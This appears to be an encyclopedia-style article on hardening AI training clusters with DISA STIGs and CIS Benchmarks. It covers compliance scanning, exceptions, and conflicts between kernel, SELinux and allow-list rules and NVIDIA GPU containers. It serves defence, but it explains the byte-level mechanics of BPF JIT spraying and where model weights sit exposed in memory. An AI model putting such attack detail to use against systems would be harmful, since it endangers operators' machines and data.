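# Server-hardening baselines (DISA STIGs and CIS Benchmarks) on AI compute clusters

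## Hardening baselines and the parts of an AI cluster

A hardening baseline is a published list of security settings for one kind of computer system, such as a version of Linux or a model of network switch. Each rule includes instructions for checking the setting and correcting it. Two US organisations publish the best-known baselines. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the US military's computing, publishes the Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs), and the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes the CIS Benchmarks. Both were developed around office computers and ordinary servers. An AI cluster connects hundreds or thousands of servers full of specialised chips over a very fast network so that they can train or run one large model together. Operators who apply these baselines to AI clusters find that some rules fit badly.

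### Why default settings are permissive

A vendor ships one product to customers whose networks it has never seen. A setting that refuses old protocols will break some customer's backup job, so the vendor has a reason to leave it off. Quinn and Heiserman (2026), in *National Checklist Program for IT Products*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that many products may therefore be vulnerable out of the box. The usual weaknesses, according to CIS, are open ports, default accounts and passwords, outdated protocols and unneeded pre-installed software.

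Patching does not fix insecure settings. A patch replaces defective code, while hardening changes the behaviour of code that works as its maker intended. A fully patched server that still has its factory password admits anyone who knows it, and no patch will change that because the code has no defect. Hardening, in turn, does not remove defects such as a memory error in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

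Hardening overlaps with patching because an administrator can switch off a feature with a publicly known flaw until a patch is available. An attacker also can't exploit a service that never runs, even if it has a flaw that nobody has found yet. But Quinn and Heiserman state that no checklist (their general word for a baseline) makes a system completely secure. CIS also notes that settings drift when staff loosen them to install new software.

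### Who writes the baselines

DISA has worked on STIGs since 1998 to protect the Defense Department's information systems, according to the agency's own account, *DISA unveils Cyber.mil as new home of cybersecurity standards* (Johnson, 2019). By 2019 the agency's portal held more than 350 guides, and DISA was issuing new releases every quarter.

A Security Requirements Guide (SRG) sets out the requirements for a whole family of technology, such as operating systems. A STIG turns those requirements into settings for one product. According to DISA's *Vendor STIG Process Guide* (2025), DISA sends the vendor a template containing the SRG requirements. The vendor marks each one as configurable, inherently met, not met or not applicable, then writes a "check" and a "fix" for each configurable requirement.

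One check in the guide covers network file systems, the remote disks that a Linux machine uses as if they were its own. The administrator lists them with a single command, and if any lacks the `nosuid` option, the machine has a finding, DISA's term for a failed rule. Without that option, a program planted on the remote disk could run with the rights of the program's owner, which could be root, the administrator account that controls the whole machine. Each rule also has a severity. CAT I marks a weakness that, if exploited, leads directly and immediately to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and CAT III marks one that only degrades other protections.

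Johnson says DISA's experts can write a STIG themselves, write it with other government bodies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), or guide the vendor in writing it. Vendors now usually write them, according to *Security Technical Implementation Guides*, a training course from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Not every vendor gets a STIG. The biggest factor in DISA's decision is how widely the Defense Department uses the product, so software that is very common in AI laboratories but rare in the military has a weak case for getting one.

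CIS grew out of a meeting of business and government leaders in Washington in August 2000. CIS's *Celebrating 20 Years of Cybersecurity* (2020) connects the meeting to a rash of cyber-attacks. The first CIS Benchmark, for the Solaris operating system, appeared the same year. Clint Kreitner, CIS's first chief executive, told Datamation, a trade publication, that CIS began with Solaris because companies ran so many Sun servers. He complained that vendors left services wide open and left security to users who lacked the knowledge and time for it.

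The STIGs and the CIS Benchmarks were close from the start. Tony Sager led the NSA groups that wrote the agency's security guides before he joined CIS. In CIS's *20 Years of Creating Confidence in the Connected World*, he calls those guides and the STIGs "a sort of spiritual ancestor" of the Benchmarks. In 2002, DISA and the NSA worked on a joint Benchmark for Windows 2000.

Volunteer experts, vendors and CIS staff draft each CIS Benchmark, debate it in discussion threads and publish it once they reach consensus, after a final review that CIS says takes two weeks on average. Each recommendation gives a setting, the reason for it and its likely impact. Recommendations come in two levels, which Google Cloud's *CIS Kubernetes Benchmark* describes for the widely used Kubernetes Benchmark. Level 1 recommendations are meant to be practical and to keep the product useful. Level 2 recommendations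 are for environments where security is paramount, and they may reduce functionality or speed.

The Defense Department must follow STIGs, while a private company adopts STIGs or CIS Benchmarks by choice or because a contract or industry standard refers to them. Quinn and Heiserman observe that military organisations can standardise their hardware and software and so tolerate stricter settings. They call those settings a "high-water mark" for civilian agencies and advise testing each one before wide use. An AI company that adopts a whole STIG is in much the same position as those agencies, and its hardware is more unusual than theirs.

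### How a baseline differs from a control catalogue

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that sits a level above both families. NIST presents it as suitable for organisations of any size and for systems from supercomputers to household devices, so its wording has to be general. The control on configuration settings, CM-6, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-6 Configuration Settings*, requires an organisation to choose settings that reflect "the most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements", apply them, approve any deviations and monitor changes. It does not specify ports, files or password lengths. For those, its discussion text refers the reader to common secure configurations such as STIGs, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-6* shows.

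The CIS Benchmark for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, requires permissions of 600 or stricter on the file that defines the cluster's central control service, so only the file's owner may read or change it. A script can check that in a moment, whereas a person has to judge whether CM-6 is satisfied. DISA built its current process to turn broad controls like CM-6 into testable rules. Its team broke the NIST controls into what one member, quoted in DVIDS's *DISA Team Develops New STIG Process*, called "single, actionable, measurable items". Every STIG rule now has a reference number that traces back through the SRG to a control in the catalogue.

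CM-6 allows for operational requirements, but a STIG gives values that suit a typical installation of the product. The operator of an unusual system has to account for its requirements by tailoring the STIG or documenting exceptions.

### The parts of a cluster

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones: access, management, computing and storage. It covers scientific computing in general, but an AI training cluster has the same layout. In a cluster that only serves finished models to customers, the access zone may be a web service instead of a login point for researchers.

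**Login nodes** are the entrance to the cluster. Researchers connect to them from outside to edit and compile programs and submit jobs. Several people share each node and can often see one another's commands. The access zone also contains data transfer nodes, which many sites don't put behind an ordinary firewall because it would slow the traffic. Guo and colleagues consider the access zone easy to harden compared with the rest of the cluster, since its machines behave much like business servers and the usual tools work on them.

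**Head nodes**, or management nodes, hold the operating-system images, the configuration database, the logs and the services that identify users. Ordinary users have no direct access to them. The other machines get their software and settings from the head nodes, so an intruder who controls a head node can change all of those machines.

**The scheduler** decides which job runs on which machines and when. Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, works through a queue of jobs, while Kubernetes, which comes from web services, keeps a declared set of programs running. Both need high privileges because they act on behalf of every user.

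**GPU nodes** are the servers that run the cluster's AI computations. Each has ordinary processors and memory plus several accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), suited to the arithmetic of AI models. Some nodes have no disk of their own. A cluster may have a handful of nodes or tens of thousands. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on the configuration, root access on one compute node may be equivalent to root access on all of them.

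**The fabric** is the high-speed network between GPU nodes, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet. A slower, separate Ethernet network normally carries management traffic.

**Shared storage** is typically a parallel file system such as Lustre, which spreads each file over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read at once. The nodes that mount the file system, rather than the storage servers, enforce most of its access rules. A rogue machine that mounts it therefore controls all the data on it.

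**The baseboard management controller (BMC)** is a small computer on each server's main board, with its own processor, firmware and network connection. It keeps running when the server is off. An administrator, or anyone who steals the administrator's password, can use it to restart the server, watch its console or boot it from a different disk image. The server's operating system can detect little of what the BMC is doing.

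**The container layer** packages a program with the libraries it needs. A container runtime starts the package and uses Linux kernel features to limit what the program can see, how much memory it can use and which requests it can make to the kernel. The runtime also controls which of the host's devices the container can access, and on a GPU node these have to include the GPUs. All containers on a node share one kernel, so their isolation from each other depends on that kernel's security.

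### Where the weights sit

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, and a trillion take up two terabytes.

Model weights at rest are files on shared storage, often split into pieces for faster loading. Training creates more copies because the cluster saves a checkpoint of the model at intervals in case a machine fails. Older checkpoints may move to archive storage, and recent ones may also sit on fast local disks in or near the GPU nodes. File permissions determine which accounts can open these files. Disk encryption protects them if someone steals a drive, but not if a program reads them through an authorised account.

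When a job starts, a process on each GPU node opens the weight files, and the storage software copies their contents over the network into host memory, the server's ordinary memory. Anyone with root on that node can then read the weights there. The operating system may keep recently read data in memory after the job ends, until something else needs the space.

The GPU driver next copies the weights into the accelerator's own memory, though some systems move them there directly from storage. The weights stay there for as long as the model runs, normally unencrypted because the chip has to multiply with them. File permissions no longer apply there. Instead, the driver and the accelerator hardware keep one program from accessing another's data.

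A 140-gigabyte model does not fit on an accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, so operators split it over several accelerators, and large models span several servers. The data that crosses the fabric depends on how the model is split. With some methods, the accelerators exchange mostly intermediate results. In a common training method, each accelerator stores only a slice of the weights and collects the other slices from other accelerators just before it needs them, so the weights cross the fabric repeatedly. At the next checkpoint, the weights travel back to storage.

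### What sets a cluster apart from an office or web server

The administrator of a web server knows which programs should run on it and can block the rest, but a research cluster is meant to run new programs. Guo and colleagues describe users who regularly modify and recompile their own software to make it faster and share the results between teams, with little routine reporting of security flaws. A rule that removes compilers or allows only approved programs prevents some of the work the cluster is meant to support.

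GPU nodes also differ from office servers in their drivers. The GPU driver, the fabric's driver and usually the storage client load code into the kernel, where a mistake can expose the whole node. That code comes from outside the standard operating system and has to match the kernel version. A rule about kernel modules or a prompt kernel update can therefore stop a GPU node from working, though it would go unnoticed on an office server.

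The fabric is fast because it bypasses the operating system. With remote direct memory access, a network card reads or writes another server's memory without involving that server's kernel in each transfer. Guo and colleagues point out that the kernel's protections are then lost, including SELinux, the Linux feature that confines programs to permitted actions. Many baseline rules configure these protections, so a node can pass all of those rules even though its heaviest traffic bypasses the protections.

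DISA publishes a STIG for a supercomputer operating system, the Tri-Lab Operating System Stack, in a version from April 2026. According to NIST's *Tri-Lab Operating System Stack (TOSS) 5 STIG* (2026), the STIG's requirements come from the SRG for general-purpose operating systems. Operators are meant to use it alongside separate STIGs for networks and applications. Quinn and Heiserman now include AI systems, both hardware and software, among the things checklists are meant to cover.

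The last difference is how concentrated the value is. An intruder on one office computer gets that person's files and has to move to other machines to get more. On an AI cluster, a single set of weights can represent months of work and a very large computing bill, and anyone who copies it can run the model elsewhere. NIST has a category for machines whose contents justify giving up function for security, and machines that hold the weights plainly belong in it. But researchers' jobs need access to those weights all day, and the researchers need the function that would be given up.

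## From written rule to scanned machine

Administrators usually control a Linux server over SSH, a protocol that gives them an encrypted command line on a remote machine. Both the STIGs and the CIS Benchmarks forbid logging in directly as root over SSH. One line in a configuration file enforces the ban, so the rule is easy to trace from the control catalogue to a running machine.

### The ban on root login

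The rule starts from control IA-2 in SP 800-53. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, reproduces the control in *Identification and Authentication (IA)*. IA-2 requires an organisation to identify each user uniquely. One of its enhancements, IA-2(5), requires people to prove who they are individually before they can use a shared account. Neither text mentions Linux or SSH.

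DISA's SRG for operating systems turns the enhancement into a software requirement. Under *SRG-OS-000109-GPOS-00056*, an operating system must make people log in with their own credentials, such as a personal password, before they use a "group authenticator". One of the requirement's examples is the Unix root account. If several administrators share it, the logs show that root did something but not who was using the account.

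The STIG for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 (RHEL 9), a commercial version of Linux, applies the requirement to one program, the SSH server. The table shows the STIG's rule, *RHEL 9 must not permit direct logons to the root account*, next to the matching CIS recommendation, as reproduced by the scanning-software vendor Tenable in *5.1.22 Ensure sshd PermitRootLogin is disabled*.

| Part | STIG rule for RHEL 9 | CIS recommendation |
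|---|---|---|
| Identifier | RHEL-09-255045, also V-257985 | 5.1.22 (the number varies between Linux Benchmarks) |
| Grade | CAT II | Level 1 |
| Reason | Ties each action to a person and reduces direct attacks on root's password | Makes administrators use their own accounts first, which leaves an audit trail |
| Required setting | `PermitRootLogin no` | `PermitRootLogin no` |
| Fix | Add or change the line, then restart the SSH server | Put the line above any "Include" or "Match" entries |

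The STIG rule also lists the reference numbers that link it to the catalogue, CCI-000770 and CCI-004045.

To check the setting, the administrator starts the SSH server in a debugging mode that lists the configuration files it reads, then searches those files for the keyword. The machine has a finding if the line is missing, commented out or set to anything other than "no". A newly installed machine can therefore fail, even though its default is fairly cautious. According to Tenable, the default value is `prohibit-password`, which lets root log in with a cryptographic key but not with a password. Since that default already prevents an attacker from getting in by guessing root's password over SSH, the rule mainly adds accountability.

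DISA uses CAT II for weaknesses that could lead to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability but don't directly cause one. This rule fits that category because an attacker still needs root's key or password. CIS assigns Levels by practicality rather than danger, so failing a Level 1 recommendation can be more dangerous than failing a Level 2 one.

CIS also marks each recommendation as automated or manual. A script can fully check an automated one, such as the permissions on a file, but a person has to assess a manual one, such as whether a time limit is appropriate for the site. Google Cloud publishes its own results for one of its Kubernetes products against 59 recommendations on the cluster's central services. The product passes 44, fails 6 and gets a warning on 9, all of which are manual.

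### Files that a scanner can read

Checking hundreds of rules on thousands of servers takes a program, so the rules must be in a form it can run. The Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP) is a family of standard formats for this purpose. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity* (2014), the instruction that sets the department's security policy, requires military systems to comply with SCAP and requires DISA to use it for the STIGs.

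XCCDF, the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format, holds each rule in the checklist, with its severity and the reason for it. It also holds profiles, which are named selections of rules. OVAL, the Open Vulnerability and Assessment Language, holds the tests, such as which file to open and what text to look for. A third format, CPE, names the products a checklist covers, so that a scanner doesn't run the tests for one version of Linux on another. DISA bundles all three into a single file called a data stream, according to *FAQ Topics* on DoD Cyber Exchange, the department's portal for STIGs.

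An XCCDF file with no OVAL tests is useful only to a person, who can open it in a web browser and work through the checks. DISA does not automate everything. For example, the SCC scanner can handle SCAP files for Debian, a free version of Linux, but according to the FAQ, DISA will not release any.

### An OpenSCAP run

OpenSCAP is a free scanner that reads these files. A user's post on Red Hat's forum, *NVIDIA drivers not working on RHEL 8.8 after applying DISA STIG*, lists the commands for a typical run, up to the reboot in step 4.

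1. The administrator chooses a profile. The user picked the STIG profile from the RHEL 8 data stream. It comes from the SCAP Security Guide, an open-source project that writes rules and tests for several baselines, so the tests are not DISA's own and the two can disagree.
2. The command `oscap xccdf eval` scans the machine. It runs the tests and saves the results as a data file for programs and a web page for people. It does not change any settings.
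3. The command `oscap xccdf generate fix` reads the results and writes a shell script that corrects the failed rules. Some rules have no scripted fix. No script can safely repartition a disk that is in use, for example.
4. The administrator runs the script as root and restarts the machine.
5. A second scan shows which fixes worked and which rules still need attention.

After the restart, NVIDIA's tool for checking the GPUs no longer ran on the user's machine. The scanner tests settings but not whether the machine can still run its workloads, so an operator should try the script on a spare node first.

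The scripted fix for root login, which the monitoring company Datadog reproduces, is more complicated than the written one. The script deletes existing `PermitRootLogin` lines from the SSH server's main configuration file and its supplementary files, and creates a new supplementary file whose name starts with "00". On RHEL 9, the SSH server reads that file early and keeps the first value it finds. Red Hat has a support article for administrators who later write `PermitRootLogin yes` in the main file and find that root still can't log in.

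DISA tells vendors to write fixes that leave a machine in the same state whether they run once or many times. An operator can then run the same script on every node at regular intervals without first checking which nodes need it.

### Reading a compliance score

Scanners usually sum up a run as a percentage. Suppose a STIG profile has 400 rules and a GPU node passes 380 of them:

380 ÷ 400 = 0.95, or 95%

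Suppose two nodes are each checked against 400 rules and both score 95%. The first has 20 CAT III failures, each of which weakens some other protection. The second has 19 CAT III failures and one CAT I failure, which lets anyone who knows about it take over the node. The scores match because the calculation gives every rule equal weight. Fixing the 19 minor failures on the second node would raise its score to 399 out of 400, or 99.75%, but leave it just as easy to take over. A report therefore needs the number of open CAT I findings next to the percentage.

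The percentage also depends on which rules are counted. Google Cloud's product passes 44 of 59 recommendations, or 75%. If the nine warnings are excluded because nobody has judged them yet, it passes 44 of 50, or 88%. An operator who removes all 20 failed rules from the 400-rule profile gets 380 out of 380. That may be legitimate if there is a good reason for each removal, but readers can't tell that from the score alone.

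Averaging scores over a whole cluster loses even more information. An average of 95% could mean that every node fails the same 20 rules, or that 19 nodes in 20 pass every rule and the twentieth fails them all.

### Exceptions and authorization

Some failures are deliberate. For example, a cluster's management software might log in to every GPU node as root, and the operator may not be able to change that soon. The operator then has two options besides switching the software off.

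An exception means that the organization accepts the failure and documents its approval, as CM-6 requires. For root login, it might document that only the head node can connect, that the head node must use a key, and that a separate log records which administrator started each session. Those measures meet much of the rule's purpose even though the scanner still reports a finding.

A plan of action and milestones (POA&M) lists the failure as a weakness to be corrected, along with the person responsible and the deadline. FedRAMP lets a cloud provider combine new findings from its monthly configuration scans into one POA&M item, according to *CM-6 Configuration Settings (L)(M)(H)*, Cloudaware's copy of the programme's requirements.

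In the US military, these papers go to an authorizing official, who decides whether the system may run. The Department of Defense requires this person to be a US citizen and a department official with the authority to take formal responsibility for the risk. The decision, called an authorization to operate, covers a whole system and draws on much more than scan results. It is the fifth of six steps. The organisation first categorises the system, then selects, implements and assesses its controls. After authorization, monitoring continues for as long as the system runs.

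The official also inherits gaps that no administrator can close. When a vendor marks a requirement as not met, DISA has the vendor propose a mitigation and rate the severity of the gap without it. DISA does not certify products for the department's use, so no DISA certificate supports a supplier's claim that its GPU server is "STIG-certified".

### Who has to comply

A 2014 Department of Defense instruction, amended in 2019, requires the head of each military department and defence agency to ensure that all information technology under them complies with the applicable STIGs and SRGs. The authorizing official must document and approve any exceptions.

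A CIS Benchmark can be used instead of a STIG in a few military cases. CIS quotes an older edition of the Defense Department's cloud requirements, which preferred STIGs but accepted CIS Benchmarks from cloud providers at Impact Level 2. This is the department's lowest level for cloud data and mostly covers public or otherwise less sensitive information.

FedRAMP gives CIS a larger role. Its CM-6 requirement, which myctrl.tools and Cloudaware reproduce, requires cloud providers to use STIGs where they are available. If no STIG is available, providers must use CIS guidelines up to Level 2, and if there are no CIS guidelines either, they must create a custom baseline. The checklists must be SCAP-validated or, failing that, SCAP-compatible. According to FedRAMP's *Service Configuration* (2026), FedRAMP launched consolidated rules on 24 June 2026, so providers should confirm that this order still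 applies before relying on it.

The military uses a different order of sources when a product has no STIG. The DoD Cyber Exchange tells administrators to look first for a STIG for an earlier version of the product, keep the checks and fixes that still work, and use the SRG to cover new features. If no related STIG exists, they work from the most relevant SRG and use the vendor's documentation as a guide to the settings. DISA's *Application Security and Development STIG*, an archived set of answers from 2016, allowed CIS Benchmarks and other industry guidance only when there was no SRG either. Military users may deploy a product without a STIG if the mission needs it and the authorizing official agrees.

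An AI company that sells the government access to a model through FedRAMP has to harden the servers that run that service. A separate cluster where it trained the model would normally fall outside the authorization, even though both may hold copies of the same weights.

### Thousands of nodes from one image

A full scan of 10,000 nodes against 400 rules produces four million results. If every node fails the same 20 rules, the scan produces 200,000 findings from only 20 problems. Operators of large clusters therefore try to make the nodes identical and fix failures at their common source.

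Administrators can apply the baseline while the operating system is being installed. Penguin Solutions' *Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIG)* describes this process for ClusterWareAI, the company's cluster management software. The administrator adds four lines to the answer file for an automatic installation. These lines specify the SCAP Security Guide and its STIG profile, which the installer then applies. The company calls this basic STIG support.

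Administrators can also harden one machine, save its disk as an image and copy the image to every node. Nodes without disks load the image over the network each time they start, so a restart wipes out any local change, including an administrator's hurried fix or an intruder's tampering. But any mistake in the image, or anything an intruder adds to it, reaches every node.

Running nodes need to be scanned as well as the image, because some settings take effect only on a running machine, including kernel startup options and how the node mounts shared storage. During a long training run, a node may also go weeks without a restart, and its settings can drift in that time. FedRAMP's 2026 rules call for providers to manage configuration through automation and review it persistently for drift. On a GPU node, a scan takes processor time from the job, and one slow node can hold up all the others working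 on the same model. It is better to run full scans between jobs and check only a few important files while a job runs.

Cloud customers can buy an image that is already hardened. On 15 April 2026, CIS (2026) announced CIS Hardened Images for AI, which it offers through Amazon's cloud marketplace. The two products, built on Amazon Linux 2023 and Ubuntu 24.04, are one for GPU work such as training and running models and one for supercomputing and distributed jobs. According to CIS's product description, *Secure Foundations for AI Workloads on AWS*, the AI image comes with drivers and frameworks already configured. CIS also says it patches its Hardened Images regularly.

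CIS describes the new images as "aligned" to its Benchmarks, but neither the announcement nor the product description specifies Level 1 or Level 2. Both also omit driver versions, a compliance score and a list of any recommendations that CIS left out or relaxed. That list would be especially useful to an AI company because it would show which settings CIS found to conflict with GPU software. Without it, a customer can start one copy of the image, scan it against the matching Benchmark and record the failures before running any jobs. A military customer above Impact Level 2 would also have to scan it against the STIG.

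## Operating-system rules that conflict with GPUs

GPU software has to load its own code into the kernel, give containers direct access to hardware and often run programs compiled only minutes earlier, all of which hardening rules restrict. Only a handful of rules in the Linux baselines conflict with it, but any of them can leave a node unable to run GPU jobs. The clearest example is a one-line rule about eBPF, the Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel.

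### The eBPF rule

The kernel usually uses a just-in-time (JIT) compiler to translate eBPF programs into machine code before running them. The STIG for RHEL 10 requires administrators to harden this compiler by setting the kernel parameter `net.core.bpf_jit_harden` to 2. DISA grades the rule CAT II, and any other value is a finding, according to STIGAView's *RHEL 10 must enable hardening for the Berkeley Packet Filter*. STIG Viewer's *V-281337* (2026) traces the rule to SI-16, the SP 800-53 control on protecting memory. The STIG for RHEL 9 requires the same value, according to STIG Viewer's *V-257942* (2026). The STIG for TOSS 5, the supercomputer operating system, also requires the hardening.

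The hardening makes an attack called JIT spraying more difficult. Someone who loads an eBPF program can't write machine code directly but can choose the numbers in the program, which the compiler copies into the machine code. *Randomization can’t stop BPF JIT spray*, a 2016 paper, explains how the attack works on x86 processors. Each instruction that loads a number becomes the byte `b8` followed by the number's four bytes. If the attacker can use another kernel flaw to make the processor start one byte late, it executes the number as instructions. The attacker sets the fourth byte to `a8`, which combines with the next `b8` to form a harmless test instruction, and the processor continues to the next three chosen bytes. A long series of such numbers therefore forms a hidden program that runs with full kernel privileges.

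With hardening on, the compiler combines each number with a random mask and adds an instruction that recovers the original when the program runs, so the attacker's bytes no longer appear in the machine code. According to Tenable's *1.5.8 Ensure the operating system enables hardening for the BPF JIT*, a value of 2 applies this to every user's programs, including root's. A value of 1 applies it only to programs that unprivileged users load, and 0 turns it off.

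### How the rule stops a GPU container

Linux puts a container's processes into a control group (cgroup), which limits the resources they can use. In cgroup version 1, each group had a list of permitted devices, and other software could add a line to it. Version 2 replaces the list with an eBPF program, which the kernel runs to allow or refuse access whenever a process in the group tries to open a device.

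NVIDIA's original method of adding a GPU to a container has to change that program after the container runtime has already installed it:

1. The container runtime creates the control group and loads a device program that permits a few ordinary devices and refuses the rest.
2. Before the user's application starts, the runtime calls an NVIDIA program, known as a hook, which works out which GPUs the container should get.
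3. NVIDIA's library asks the kernel for the instructions of the existing device program.
4. The library adds instructions that permit the GPUs.
5. The library loads the edited program in place of the old one.

When the parameter is 2, the compiler hardens the device program in step 1, even though root loaded it. In step 3, the kernel withholds the program's instructions because they would reveal the masked numbers. The library then has nothing to edit, so the program it tries to load in step 5 is incomplete. The kernel rejects that program, and the container doesn't start. Some nodes with a value of 2 may still work, because the kernel returns the instructions to a process that has permission to see raw kernel addresses. Whether NVIDIA's tool has that permission depends on other settings and on the privileges it keeps.

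Poolside, a company that sells AI models for programming, documents this conflict for customers who run its models on their own STIG-hardened servers. It quotes an error message that NVIDIA's tool was "unable to generate new device filter program from existing programs". The same words appear in Red Hat's *NVIDIA GPU Operator fails with "load program"*, a support article about a failure in July 2024. The message in that article also shows that the kernel had processed zero instructions, as one would expect if the library had received an empty program. The public part of the article gives no cause, so the match suggests but doesn't prove that hardening was responsible.

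### Two sizes of exception

Bottlerocket is Amazon's Linux system for running containers. In February 2023, its developers lowered the parameter to 1, but only in the variants built for NVIDIA GPUs. At this value, the compiler still hardens programs from ordinary users but not those loaded by root. The runtime loads its device program as root, so NVIDIA's library can read it.

The Bottlerocket exception reduces security only slightly. To exploit it, an attacker would have to get chosen numbers into a program that a privileged process loads, and an attacker who already controls such a process usually has easier ways to take over the kernel. A scanner that applies the RHEL rule would still flag a value of 1, so an operator who copies the exception has to document it.

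Poolside makes a much wider exception, telling customers to set both `net.core.bpf_jit_harden` and `kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled` to 0. The second parameter controls whether ordinary users can load eBPF programs at all. The RHEL 9 STIG blocks them from doing so because access to these programs could reveal sensitive kernel information, according to STIGAView's *RHEL 9 must disable access to network bpf system call*.

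With both parameters at 0, any user with an account on the node can load eBPF programs, and the compiler hardens none of them, which recreates the conditions for JIT spraying. A server that runs one finished model for one customer may have only a few account holders, but a shared research node may have hundreds, and a successful attack on the kernel there would expose any weights in the node's memory.

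The second change also looks unnecessary, because NVIDIA's tool runs with administrator privileges and the ban applies only to processes without them. An operator who needs an exception can first change the compiler setting to 1, leave the ban in place and check whether GPU containers start. The compiler setting matters even with the ban on, because ordinary users can still load an older, simpler kind of packet filter, which the kernel converts to eBPF and compiles in the same way.

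### Whether current NVIDIA software still has the conflict

Since these exceptions appeared, NVIDIA has changed the default method its Container Toolkit uses to connect GPUs to containers. The toolkit's *Release Notes* date the change to version 1.18.0. The toolkit now describes the GPUs in a standard format, the Container Device Interface, before the container starts. The runtime can then write one device program that already permits the GPUs, so no other software has to read it back and edit it.

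On Kubernetes, the GPU Operator has used the new method by default since version 25.10.0, according to NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support*. A later version, 26.7.0, includes version 1.20.0 of the toolkit, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the GPU Operator. A cluster with current software and default settings should therefore be able to keep the STIG value of 2.

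NVIDIA has deprecated the old method but still supports it for cases that require it, and an administrator can switch the GPU Operator back to it. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* page associates the hook with the `--gpus` option in Docker, a common tool for running containers on a single machine. Some Slurm clusters use Enroot, a container tool that calls NVIDIA's command-line program directly, so a new default in the runtime may not affect them.

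Poolside's current instructions still include both exceptions. An operator should test whether they are needed before copying them or assuming that an upgrade has removed the problem. For a short test, the operator can set the value to 2 on a spare node, restart the node, and start a GPU container in each of the ways that users do. If only one way fails, moving the users who rely on it to the new method may be easier than weakening the kernel setting for everybody.

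### A gap in SELinux policy

In August 2025, a different change to device programs broke GPU containers on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. SELinux was part of the cause. Red Hat's *OCP 4.18.22*, the original bug report, describes a GPU Operator installation that failed every time on version 4.18.22 but worked on 4.18.21. The operator's validator, a container that checks whether GPUs are usable, never started. The other GPU components waited for it, so users could not run GPU jobs.

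The update had replaced version 1.21 of crun, the program that starts the containers, with version 1.23. The older version passed its device rules to systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, and systemd turned them into an eBPF program. The newer version prepared the eBPF program itself and had systemd attach it. Red Hat's developers made the change to avoid converting the rules several times and to avoid the limits of systemd's rule format, according to Red Hat's *crun uses BPFProgram=device*.

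The SELinux policy didn't yet allow the new arrangement. The node's log for 10 August shows that systemd got a "Permission denied" error when it tried to create the program, and NVIDIA's hook failed a moment later. Red Hat's *Impact OCP 4.18.22* attributes the failure to this gap.

The engineers who reported the bug got the GPU software running by adding `no-cgroups = true` to NVIDIA's configuration, which stops NVIDIA's tool from changing the device rules. This is weak evidence that the setting works for ordinary jobs, because the validator runs as a privileged container and already has wide access to devices. Red Hat also suggested switching the GPU nodes from crun to runc, another program that starts containers. The lasting fix was a corrected SELinux policy in version 2.235.0-3 of the `container-selinux` package. Red Hat's *NVIDIA GPU operator validator pod fails on OpenShift 4 using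 crun* lists only OpenShift versions 4.18.22 and 4.18.23 as affected.

No hardening rule had changed. SELinux was on before and after the update, so a compliance scan would have given the same result for that rule both times. An operator needs to run a GPU container after every system update and every change to the baseline.

The fix also left SELinux on, whereas administrators under pressure sometimes turn it off. Dupont (2023) reported an earlier case in which SELinux stopped containers from mapping NVIDIA's device files into memory, even though the setting that lets containers use devices was on. For some such permission errors, NVIDIA suggests the option `label=disable` on its troubleshooting page, but warns that it removes SELinux separation from the container. If a program then escapes the container's other limits, SELinux won't confine it on the host. A narrower exception is a small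 local policy that permits only the blocked action on the GPU's device files. The administrator can build it from the denial in the log and remove it once the vendor corrects the main policy.

### Program allow-listing

An allow-list lets only listed programs run on a machine, so an intruder who copies an attack tool onto it can't start the tool. The RHEL 10 STIG requires an allow-list, enforced by `fapolicyd`, a background service that checks files as programs open or run them. The rule is CAT II. STIGAView's *RHEL 10 must be configured to employ a deny-all, permit-by-exception policy* reproduces DISA's warning that a badly configured list may make the system unusable.

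DISA also warns that `fapolicyd` can cause problems with containers because its interface doesn't recognise namespaces. A namespace gives a container its own view of the machine, including its own set of files. The program at `/usr/bin/python3` in a container may be a different file from the one at the same path on the host, and `fapolicyd` can't reliably determine which file a path refers to. Since most AI jobs run in containers, this affects much of a GPU node's work.

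Driver installation can also fail under `fapolicyd`. In *RHEL8 nvidia driver installation with fapolicy in restrictive*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the installer worked only when `fapolicyd` was stopped or in permissive mode, which reports violations without blocking them. The installer had unpacked itself into a temporary directory and tried to load a test library from there. The log shows that `fapolicyd` denied access to that library, so the cause is clearer than in most forum reports.

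The easiest remedy is to install the driver from the operating system's signed packages. By default, `fapolicyd` trusts files installed by the package manager, so the administrator doesn't have to list them individually. If the administrator must use NVIDIA's self-unpacking installer, they can take the node out of service, switch to permissive mode, install the driver, add its files to the list of trusted files and turn enforcement back on. DISA's fix for the rule also starts in permissive mode, so that administrators can correct the list before enforcement might lock them out.

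Allowing a whole directory is riskier. Red Hat's bug report *Rules to enable dracut execution are too loose* criticises a rule that let root run anything under `/var/tmp`, where any user can create files. The rule was there for dracut, the tool that builds the small system image a machine loads at startup, but according to the report, dracut worked without it.

Even a careful allow-list suits only some GPU nodes. A node that serves one finished model runs the same programs every day, so its operator can list them if the containers work under `fapolicyd`. On a research node, people compile new programs all day, and the TOSS STIG drops allow-listing for that kind of machine. An operator who also drops it has to document the exception and accept that an intruder with a user account can run their own tools. Other controls have to limit what those tools can reach.

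### No-execute temporary directories

Any user can write to `/tmp`, `/var/tmp` and `/dev/shm`, so intruders often put their tools there. The baselines require administrators to mount these directories with the `noexec` option, which stops the kernel from running programs stored in them. The protection is modest because a user can still pass a script in `/tmp` to an interpreter such as Python.

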